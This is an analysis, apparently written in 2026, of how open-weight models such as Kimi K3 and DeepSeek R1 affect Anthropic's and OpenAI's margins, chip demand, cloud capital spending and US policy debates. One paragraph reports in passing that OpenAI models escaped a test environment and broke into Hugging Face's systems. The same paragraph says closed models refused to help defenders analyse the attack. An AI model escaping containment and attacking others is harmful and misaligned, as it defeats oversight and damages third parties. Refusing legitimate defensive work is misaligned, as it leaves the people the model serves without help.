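On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, and it added third-quarter results a week later. The table combines figures from Sacra, Rijo and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The first-quarter figures for computing costs, operating result and margin are approximate because they come from subtracting later quarters from published totals.

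| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of those costs | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
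| Adjusted operating margin | About −13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, in dollars as well as in percentages. It added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable donations, fell by four percentage points but was still higher than the figure for the first half of the year. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register as putting that figure at around 10%.

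The filing's 15% margin also replaces the 11% that Anthropic had given prospective investors. If usage and costs stayed the same, a 10% price cut would remove about two-thirds of the adjusted profit at a 15% margin, compared with nearly all of it at 11%.

Anthropic blames the lower margin mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term computing power. It doesn't disclose how much more this cost than computing power under long-term contracts. If the short-term price was 50% higher, Anthropic would have paid about $1.7 billion extra, nearly three times the $600 million it lost to price reductions and discounts.

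Without the price cuts, and with the same usage, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and the adjusted margin about 18%. The cuts can therefore account for roughly three of the four percentage points by which the margin fell, but only because other costs, such as salaries, grew more slowly than revenue and offset much of the rise in computing costs. That rise still seems to have reduced the margin more than the price cuts did.

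The $600 million is about 3.4% of what revenue would otherwise have been. Mozilla's figures imply that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 fell much faster, by about 24% a quarter on average over 45 months. Anthropic largely avoids that decline because its customers keep moving to newer models. But the $600 million leaves out some of the harm that open weights might do, because Anthropic also loses revenue, without cutting any price, when a customer moves from Fable to Sonnet or sends its easy tasks to Kimi.

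Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing costs gives a rough lower limit on its margin. If all those costs had gone on serving customers, Anthropic would have kept 52% of its revenue in the second quarter and 42% in the third, before other direct costs. As Sacra points out, the ratio is not itself a gross margin, because computing costs also cover work other than answering customers' requests.

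Kimi K3 appeared early in the third quarter and may have contributed to the slowdown, but quarterly revenue doesn't isolate its effect. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives several other reasons: users disliked recent versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, Fable's rules on keeping customer data put off some buyers, and business use may dip in summer. Most of these concern closed competitors or Anthropic's own products. Growth of 144% was also unlikely to continue.

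Anthropic's failure to meet a profit forecast is also poor evidence of damage. In early July, about a week before Moonshot announced K3, SemiAnalysis predicted that Anthropic would make a third-quarter profit of over $1 billion. Anthropic instead reported an operating loss of $567 million, but that included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion and beaten the forecast.

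### OpenAI's margins

OpenAI's audited results for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron that the Financial Times verified. The operating loss was $1.60 for every dollar of revenue.

OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025, the year DeepSeek released R1. The Information, cited by 心怡, attributes the fall to the cost of serving free ChatGPT users. About 59 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were paying. The reported cause is not price cuts forced by open weights, though free rivals may have made it harder for OpenAI to charge the rest of its users.

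OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) kept growing, passing $25 billion in February 2026. Patience writes that by October it was closer to $50 billion, and that shares in chip and cloud companies fell because earlier reports had said $70 billion. Open-weight competition might partly explain the shortfall, but so might competition from Anthropic, which was selling to many of the same business customers.

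### What Anthropic's filing discloses about risk

Anthropic spends about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page prospectus on risks to its business. These include competition, regulation, a dispute with the Pentagon and possible catastrophes caused by AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to Mowshowitz's close reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A lab that believes this has a strong reason to stay ahead whatever happens to the price of older models.

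The filing also shows that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers that large have the most to gain from building their own models on open weights, as Cursor did.

Most of Anthropic's customers could also leave quickly. Charges based on usage made up 79% of revenue, and at the end of September contracts covered only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than the company earned in the third quarter. But Anthropic had firm commitments to pay $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If open-weight models forced its prices down, its revenue could therefore fall long before its largest costs did.

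## Chip demand and capital spending after the shocks

If open-weight models make AI less profitable, cloud companies might build fewer data centres, leaving closed labs with less computing power for training. Some investors feared this after the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Others predicted that cheaper AI would increase use so much that demand for chips would rise.

### When cheaper AI needs more chips

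CNBC's *DeepSeek batters Nvidia but reinforces AI trend* reported in January 2025 that investors worried AI models "don't actually need billions of dollars' worth of expensive chips". An analyst at BofA Securities wrote that if training had become so cheap, the largest cloud companies' AI revenues and costs would probably both be lower in the long run. Nvidia called DeepSeek's R1 "an excellent AI advancement", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes.

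Whether the same happens with chips depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose the price of a token falls to a fraction *p* of what it was, and the chip time needed to produce it falls to a fraction *c*. If the elasticity is a constant ε, total chip use is multiplied by

c × p^(−ε)

When a more efficient model halves both the price and the chips needed per token, chip use rises only if ε is above 1. If the price falls because the seller accepts a thinner margin, *c* stays at 1 and chip use rises whenever ε is above zero. The lab in the earlier example did this when it cut its price from $10 to $7 per million tokens while still spending $4 to serve them.

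| Elasticity | Chip use if price and chip time both halve | Chip use after the cut from $10 to $7 | Lab's gross profit after that cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | +20% | −40% |
| 1 | No change | +43% | −29% |
| 1.5 | +41% | +71% | −15% |
| 2 | +100% | +104% | +2% |

The last column assumes that the lab keeps all its customers. Even so, it loses money at elasticities that would delight a chipmaker.

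Investors saw R1 as an efficiency gain, so the Jevons condition was the right test. Kimi K3 was closer to the second case, because it launched at the price of a mid-range Claude model and needs a lot of hardware. *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3* (Lango, 2026) draws roughly this distinction for investors and argues that model providers may earn less per task while their suppliers earn more because there are more tasks.

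Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI is just above 1. At an elasticity of 1.1, a model that halved both the price of AI and the chip time it needs would raise total chip use by only 7%. Long-run elasticity could be higher, since companies need time to build products around cheap AI.

The formula also covers only inference. Labs buy training chips out of expected profit, so demand for those chips can move in the opposite direction from inference demand. If 60 of every 100 chips do inference and 40 do training, a 20% rise in inference chips and a 40% cut in training chips reduce the total to 96.

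### Spending after R1

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the DeepSeek sell-off, and $39.1 billion in the next. Quarterly growth slowed from 16% in the last quarter before the sell-off to 10% and then 5%, before rising to 25%. The American government's restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, imposed in April 2025, are enough to explain much of the slowdown.

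Nvidia's largest customers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The table uses *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), Charles Fitzgerald's annual review of their capital spending, and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, both from Platformonomics.

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025, soon after the sell-off | Spent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83.9 billion | About $105 billion | $134.7 billion |
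| Microsoft | $75.6 billion | No plan for the calendar year | $118.0 billion |
| Alphabet | $52.5 billion | $75 billion | $91.5 billion |
| Meta | $39.2 billion | $60–65 billion | $72.2 billion |
| Total | $251 billion | | $416 billion |

Spending rose by 66%, compared with 62% the year before. The three companies that gave plans for the calendar year exceeded them by at least $53 billion.

Microsoft and Meta announced their spending plans before the sell-off, and neither lowered its figure afterwards. At the start of January, Microsoft announced $80 billion for its financial year to June 2025. Meta announced $60–65 billion on 24 January, four days after R1's release, and raised the figure at the end of April. Amazon and Alphabet announced their plans in the first week of February, and both said they had too little capacity. Amazon's managers said that chips were arriving more slowly than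 before, and Alphabet's said that demand exceeded what the company could supply (both quoted in Platformonomics, 2025).

Microsoft slowed its data-centre construction, gave up leases and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. The slowdown began in late 2024, before R1's release, while Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their partnership. Microsoft reversed its guidance on spending growth a quarter later.

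### Spending after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, just before the four companies reported their second-quarter results. None of them made a real cut to its capital spending plans in response. The April and July plans below come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* scoreboard for that quarter, and the October plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), also in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Planned capital spending for 2026 | April | July | October |
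|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $190 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $695–725 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's $15 billion reduction in July was due to an accounting change. The company began to assume that its buildings would last 25 years instead of 15, which moved many future leases into a category that doesn't count as capital spending. The further $5 billion reduction in October came from late deliveries by other companies.

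Not all of the increase will buy more chips, either. Amazon attributed its extra $20 billion to the higher cost of memory, so it will pay more for roughly the same equipment. Alphabet said its increase came mainly from capacity arriving sooner. Excluding Microsoft's accounting change, the lower end of the combined plan rose by $40 billion between April and July, and memory prices account for half of that.

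Actual spending in the third quarter was over $210 billion, 22% more than in the second and 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely.

Nvidia's third quarter began on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, up 110% on a year earlier, and total revenue 20% above the previous quarter's. It forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, but that quarter has an extra week, which makes forecast revenue per week only about 4% higher.

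According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud and internet companies. The other $47.5 billion, up 195%, came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. The reported growth rates imply that sales to the largest companies rose by about 71%. Companies that host open-weight models belong to the faster-growing group or rent from it, so its faster growth is consistent with wider use of open models. But the smaller clouds also rent chips to closed labs and to Microsoft, so Nvidia's split doesn't show how much of the growth is due to open weights.

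### Why spending is slow to react

These results are weaker evidence about K3's effect than their dates suggest, because the companies had committed much of the money earlier. Platformonomics describes data-centre construction as taking several years, with delays caused by permits, scarce parts and, above all, electricity. 心怡 reports that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft took on nearly $900 billion of new AI-related commitments for equipment, leases and power in the second quarter of 2026 alone. They signed most of these before K3 was public. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that a data centre usually takes another two years to bring in revenue.

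A company that lost faith in AI profits in July 2026 would therefore have kept spending for some time. Spending plans for 2027 are a better test of companies' confidence than plans for 2026, and plans for 2028 will be better still.

R1 has had longer to affect spending. Nearly two years after its release, the four companies plan to spend almost three times what they spent in 2024. This is strong evidence against the forecast that efficient open models would make most AI data centres unnecessary.

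### The shortage at Moonshot

Kimi K3 quickly gave supporters of the Jevons argument an example. On 19 July, three days after the announcement, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions, though existing subscribers kept their service. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*. Moonshot attributed the pause to requests in the first 48 hours that far exceeded its projections and a computing cluster close to capacity, according to TechNode's (2026) summary of its statement.

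The model's size helps explain the strain. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, and uses 104 billion of them (3.7%) for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a lot of calculation but little memory, because the next token may need different parameters, so all of them have to stay loaded. At four bits each, they take up at least 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so the model fits, with some room for users' conversations.

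Serving many users at once takes much more hardware. Lango reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of at least 64 high-end chips. If each chip rented for $5 an hour (an invented price), 64 chips would cost $320 an hour, or $2.8 million a year. At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, a host would have to sell about 21 million output tokens an hour to cover the rent, ignoring income from input tokens. Few companies have that much work for one model, so most will use K3 through a host.

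Lango calls the shortage the Jevons effect "in plain sight". The pause confirms that a strong open-weight model still needs a lot of chips, but it's weak evidence that K3 raised total demand for them. Some of the new users presumably moved from other models, which freed chips elsewhere. K3 also wasn't especially cheap, so people may have come for its quality or out of curiosity. And Moonshot started with few chips, partly because of American export controls. A company with ten times the capacity might have handled the same surge without a pause.

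It also happened before the weights were released. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing weights lets a developer with few chips benefit from "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Once other companies can host the model, customers the developer would have turned away add to demand for American cloud companies' chips.

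### The argument that open weights slow AI down

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in July 2026 that open weights are "decelerationist" because they reduce the return on capital spending. Ball also expected a world dominated by open weights to be a "dystopian hellscape", partly for political reasons. Ball later issued a correction, so the argument is best judged on its merits rather than as a settled position of Ball's or OpenAI's.

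The argument applies Schumpeter's point that competition removes the reward for research. A lab can charge a premium for a new model only until an open-weight developer offers something almost as good. Investors who expect that to happen soon will put less money into the next model, labs will rent fewer chips, and AI will improve more slowly. The open-weight developer may also slow down if it distils closed models or relies on closed labs to show what works.

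A shorter lead over open models can turn an investor's profit on a model into a loss. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a model that earns an extra $1.5 billion a month until an open model matches it. By Cloutier and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's lead with its first reasoning model lasted 8.5 months, and Anthropic's lead with Claude Opus 4.5 lasted 4.8 months. At this rate, the first lead would bring in $12.8 billion and the second $7.2 billion, which is less than the model cost. The dollar amounts are invented, and a real lab would still earn something after the match.

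This is a stronger argument than one based on lower prices alone. In the price-ceiling example, a release cut the lab's profit on its old and new models equally, so upgrading was still worth as much as before. A shorter lead reduces what the new model will earn. It may also push a lab to train the next model sooner to restore the premium, as the escape-competition effect in Aghion and colleagues' model would suggest, though the lab can do this only as long as someone will fund it.

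Spending kept rising after both R1 and K3, and closed labs raised far more money in 2026 than they had before either release. Investors have so far acted as if they still expect returns.

A second reply is that a shortage of supply already holds spending below what the companies want. Jassy told investors in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 or, probably, in 2027 (Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Alphabet's finance chief said the company was still short of supply, and CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026) reports that Alphabet is renting chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Suppose the four companies want to spend $900 billion, but suppliers can deliver only $740 billion worth of equipment. If open weights reduced the amount they wanted to spend to $800 billion, they would still spend $740 billion,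 and AI would not slow down.

That protection lasts only as long as the shortage. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, so it is preparing to deliver many more chips.

Wider use could also make up for the lower margin or the shorter lead. If cheap AI doubled the number of buyers and the lab in the example earned $3 billion a month, it would bring in $14.4 billion in 4.8 months, and the model would pay for itself again. But if the new buyers all choose the open model, the host and the chipmaker benefit and the lab's return stays as low as Ball feared.

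Ball's argument may matter more from now on, because the cloud companies are running short of their own cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. They will have to borrow more, and lenders and shareholders will want to know what the return is. One investment manager quoted in 金融界's *谷歌云暴涨82%难掩天量开支隐忧，七巨头“AI信仰”松动* (2026) said investors used to prefer more capital spending and now prefer less. Their impatience comes mostly from the amount being spent, but open-weight competition would give them another reason for it.

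### What spending would otherwise have been

Ball compares the actual world with one in which nobody published strong open weights. A rising total can't refute the claim, because spending might have risen faster in that other world. Capital spending grew by 66% in 2025. If it would have grown by 76% without R1, the four companies would have spent $442 billion instead of $416 billion, and R1 would have reduced investment by $26 billion in a record year. The companies' reports don't rule this out, but they also don't rule out the reverse, that spending would have grown by only 56% without R1 because fewer businesses would have taken an interest in AI.

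Companies spent more in 2025 than they had planned, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek caused the extra spending. Amazon also exceeded its forecast in 2024, spending $83.9 billion that year after predicting $75 billion in October. Companies that habitually spend more than they forecast would probably have done so in 2025 even without DeepSeek.

The records limit how large a negative effect R1 could plausibly have had. If it had halved investment in 2025, the four companies would otherwise have spent over $800 billion, more than three times their 2024 total. Chips and electricity were too scarce for them to do that. The evidence is compatible with an effect of a few per cent in either direction.

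Comparing companies that rely on model sales to different degrees would give better evidence. If open weights discourage investment, closed labs and their backers should invest less, while companies that rent chips to anyone should keep investing. Nobody has made a clean comparison yet, partly because the two groups are so closely linked.

### Chipmakers, cloud companies and closed labs

Chipmakers gain from more use of any model, open or closed, and cloud companies gain in much the same way. Jassy said Amazon could "have a wildly successful business" without its own frontier model, and noted that customers are increasingly interested in the open models that Amazon also hosts. Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of 39.4% in the second quarter of 2026.

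A closed lab gains only when customers use its models, but it pays the chipmaker and the cloud company whether or not they do. So Nvidia's record revenue is not evidence that closed labs are safe from open-weight competition. Some of that revenue is a cost that reduced Anthropic's margin in the third quarter.

In practice, cloud companies have a financial interest in the closed labs. Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent a good deal of the capacity that cloud companies are building. If competition from open-weight models left a closed lab unable to pay its bills, its cloud providers would need new customers. While computing power is scarce, they would find them quickly, perhaps among companies that host open models. In a glut they might not, and the price war among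 model developers would then hurt the cloud companies that now profit from it.

Meta differs in having no large cloud business to fall back on. It told investors in October that its Muse models are very expensive to run, but that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and that they will be profitable once revenue has grown. If Meta's prices fell as far as its costs, use would have to grow more than tenfold to keep the same number of chips busy. Meta, which develops open-weight models, is essentially investing on the assumption that the Jevons effect will hold.

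### Slower scaling and time for safety work

If Ball is right that open weights slow the growth of training, safety researchers would have more time to find ways of controlling larger models before anyone trains them. For example, if the computing power used for the largest models grew fourfold a year, it would take 3.3 years to grow a hundredfold. At threefold a year it would take 4.2 years, about ten months longer. These rates are only illustrative, and better algorithms could bring the same abilities sooner. Still, people who think safety research is behind would regard a delay as an advantage of open weights, though Ball meant it as a criticism.

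Whether slower scaling improves safety depends on the cause. A lab that trains fewer models because its profits have shrunk also has less money for safety staff and less computing time for their experiments. Ten extra months for safety work would not make up for losing half the staff who do it.

The delay could also be uneven. If closed labs slow down and open-weight developers don't, the closed labs' lead shrinks, leaving less time between a closed lab's discovery of a dangerous ability and the release of a model with that ability that anyone can download. But open-weight developers also face limits. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that Moonshot wants to train a much larger Kimi K4 and needs more of Nvidia's advanced chips to do it.

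The slowdown also might not last. Data centres built to serve customers can often train models too. Alphabet's managers told investors in February 2025 that they can move capacity between search, cloud customers and Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. If wider use of open models sustains data-centre construction while closed labs train less, many chips will be available when someone decides a bigger model is worth paying for. Progress could then speed up suddenly, and safety researchers would have less warning than if training had grown steadily.

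## What companies said and asked governments to do

Companies affected by open-weight models have commented publicly on them, often in requests to governments. These statements are hard to weigh because a company can sincerely believe a competitor's product is dangerous and also profit from saying so.

### After DeepSeek R1

On 31 January 2025, four days after the DeepSeek sell-off, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question on Reddit about releasing model weights. He said OpenAI was discussing it and added, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". Fortune used the phrase in its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), but in the full reply, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman also said that some colleagues disagreed and that a new open-source strategy wasn't OpenAI's highest priority.

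About six months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI released gpt-oss but kept its best models closed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in Gordon's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* that leading labs can sell access at a premium, while followers publish their models to show how advanced they are. On this view, R1 changed what OpenAI did with its second-best models but not its main business of selling access to its best ones.

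Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to R1 with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which he argued that DeepSeek's low training cost was no breakthrough. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged that DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, was weaker than American models from a year earlier, by an amount that would halve the expected cost again. It was therefore "totally normal" for V3 to cost one-eighth as much to train as those models. Amodei expected companies to spend any savings on smarter models, so the country with the most chips would lead. He argued that the United States should tighten its limits on chip exports to China.

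In his essay on DeepSeek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that export controls were "not a way to duck the competition" and called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He also wrote that there was "just no comparison" between Claude and DeepSeek's models at coding and some other tasks. Anthropic was raising money at the time, so it had a reason to reassure investors. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, Amodei said that people were overreacting, but that DeepSeek might now be one of the few companies able to train leading models.

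Nvidia told reporters on the day of the sell-off that DeepSeek's work was a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means getting better answers by using more computing power for each request. Quartz took Nvidia's message to be that DeepSeek would need more of its chips. A month later, when Nvidia reported its results, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised DeepSeek and called demand for Nvidia's newest chips "extraordinary", according to McKenna (2025), *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings*.

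Each executive's account of R1 suited the company's business. None of them asked the government to restrict open weights, though.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

American officials had discussed limits on Chinese AI developers well before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four ideas from 2025:

- putting several Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence
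- publishing a security advisory that would discourage companies from using their models
- allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the government's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

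Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. The next day David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when rules meant to protect the public instead protect established companies from competition. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) suggests Sacks may have been replying to Anthropic. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

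OpenAI's Dean Ball, who had argued that open weights discourage investment in AI, then predicted that the administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open models. Under that strategy, companies that feared future penalties would avoid the models without a ban. Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture for OpenAI's benefit, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, responded with personal insults. Ball clarified that weekend that this was not a proposal and that "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" was not a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Some coverage still presented the prediction as a demand, including it-daily's *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3*.

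Ball's post is poor evidence of what OpenAI wanted. A company spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open models were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that OpenAI had not explained how this framework would treat open models.

The New York Times reported that the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries had spent weeks debating whether to intervene, and that the options included sanctions and trade bans. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises that report.

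### The industry letter

On 24 July, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of others signed at once. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, but Anthropic didn't sign. The total reached 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

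The letter argues that open weights lower costs and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It also argues that they improve security, for three main reasons. First, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can run and adapt themselves. Second, closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Third, when many people can examine a model, they find more of its weaknesses and develop more safeguards. The letter concedes that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace.

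An incident that month partly supported the argument about defenders. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). This shows that a closed lab's safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker support for publishing the strongest models, since the open models already available were good enough for this job.

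The letter also defends distillation as a common technique but says "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. This wording made it possible for OpenAI, which had been warning about distillation, to sign.

### Anthropic's reply

On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Anthropic published a statement by Amodei. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

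Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger would not depend on whether the government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret. Amodei also feared that people would use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models would be misaligned. Open weights may make these dangers worse, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw them. But stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

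The statement made three requests:

1. Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling. Amodei argued that China makes too few chips of its own to build stronger models than the United States.
2. Act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. According to Amodei, it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
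3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Weaker models would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter but disputed its claim that openness favours defenders. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weakest here, because a programmer can fix a flaw and send out the correction within days, but nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a virus that quickly.

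### What the government decided

After the industry objected, the White House backed off for the time being. Axios reported in early August (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the administration's new framework for testing models before release did not restrict open models after release. Officials were still negotiating separately over limits on Chinese models.

On 14 October OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Dublin that companies adopting Chinese models should think about safety and security. "We think you want to be on more Western models on the cyber front," she said, according to Bloomberg. *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the Bloomberg report and an industry figure who attributes the warning to OpenAI's business interests. It also cites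 an Irish Times report that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as a possible source of growth.

Five days later, the Department of Homeland Security made public an order requiring 102 federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, along with other companies' software built on them (ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026)). The department had dated the order 24 July, the same day as the industry letter (EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026)), so Friar's remarks can't have prompted it.

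The order doesn't cover private companies, and no public record showed that any agency was using DeepSeek, so its direct effect on closed labs' sales is probably tiny. The indirect effect may be larger. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) expects that companies selling to the government may rely less on Chinese models, the kind of effect Ball had described. A proposed defence law would go further and bar the Pentagon from using models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and others, including versions adapted by other companies or people. That could affect products such as Composer 2, which Cursor built on a Kimi model.

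Anthropic nearly got its first request on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule also tightens controls on sales to data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the effort to stop remote use in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

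Four days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report comparing Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which became costly to remove once American networks depended on it. The committee found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. A strong American open model would put at least as much pressure on Anthropic's prices as a Chinese one, because buyers who avoid Chinese models could use it too.

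By early December the government had not banned private companies from using Chinese open-weight models, so the signatories of the industry letter had largely got what they wanted in the commercial market. Anthropic had got tighter chip controls.

### Who earns what

The table compares each company's position in July with how it makes money.

| Company | Main relevant income | Position |
|---|---|---|
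| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Opposed a ban but didn't sign the letter; asked for chip controls, action on distillation and compulsory tests |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Signed late; had warned about distillation |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services and closed models | Signed late |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services; also has a stake in OpenAI | Organised the letter |
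| Nvidia | Chips | Signed, and launched an alliance for open models |
| Meta | Advertising | Signed |
| Fireworks | Hosting open models | Signed |

Most of these positions fit how the companies make money. Companies that sell chips, hosting or advertising gain from cheap models and defended them with little hesitation. The three companies that sell leading closed models hesitated, and one never signed.

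OpenAI gave up little by signing the letter, because the letter doesn't ask any company to publish its best model and OpenAI already had an open-weight model. Refusing to sign could have hurt it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes how Anthropic's refusal added to its isolation in the industry while it was preparing to list its shares.

### Do safety warnings protect margins?

Closed labs raised some of their safety concerns well before open models were good enough to compete, which suggests they did not invent those concerns to protect their prices. In March 2024, OpenAI told the US government that developers of the most expensive models should test them for catastrophic risks before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights (OpenAI 2024). Open models such as Llama 2 were then far behind and posed little threat to OpenAI's sales. Amodei also argued for stronger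 chip controls a few weeks before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

An early date doesn't rule out a commercial motive, however. OpenAI's 2024 submission also quotes the reasons it gave in 2020 for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. They included that it could respond to misuse more easily and that the sales would help pay for its work. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these reasons mattered.

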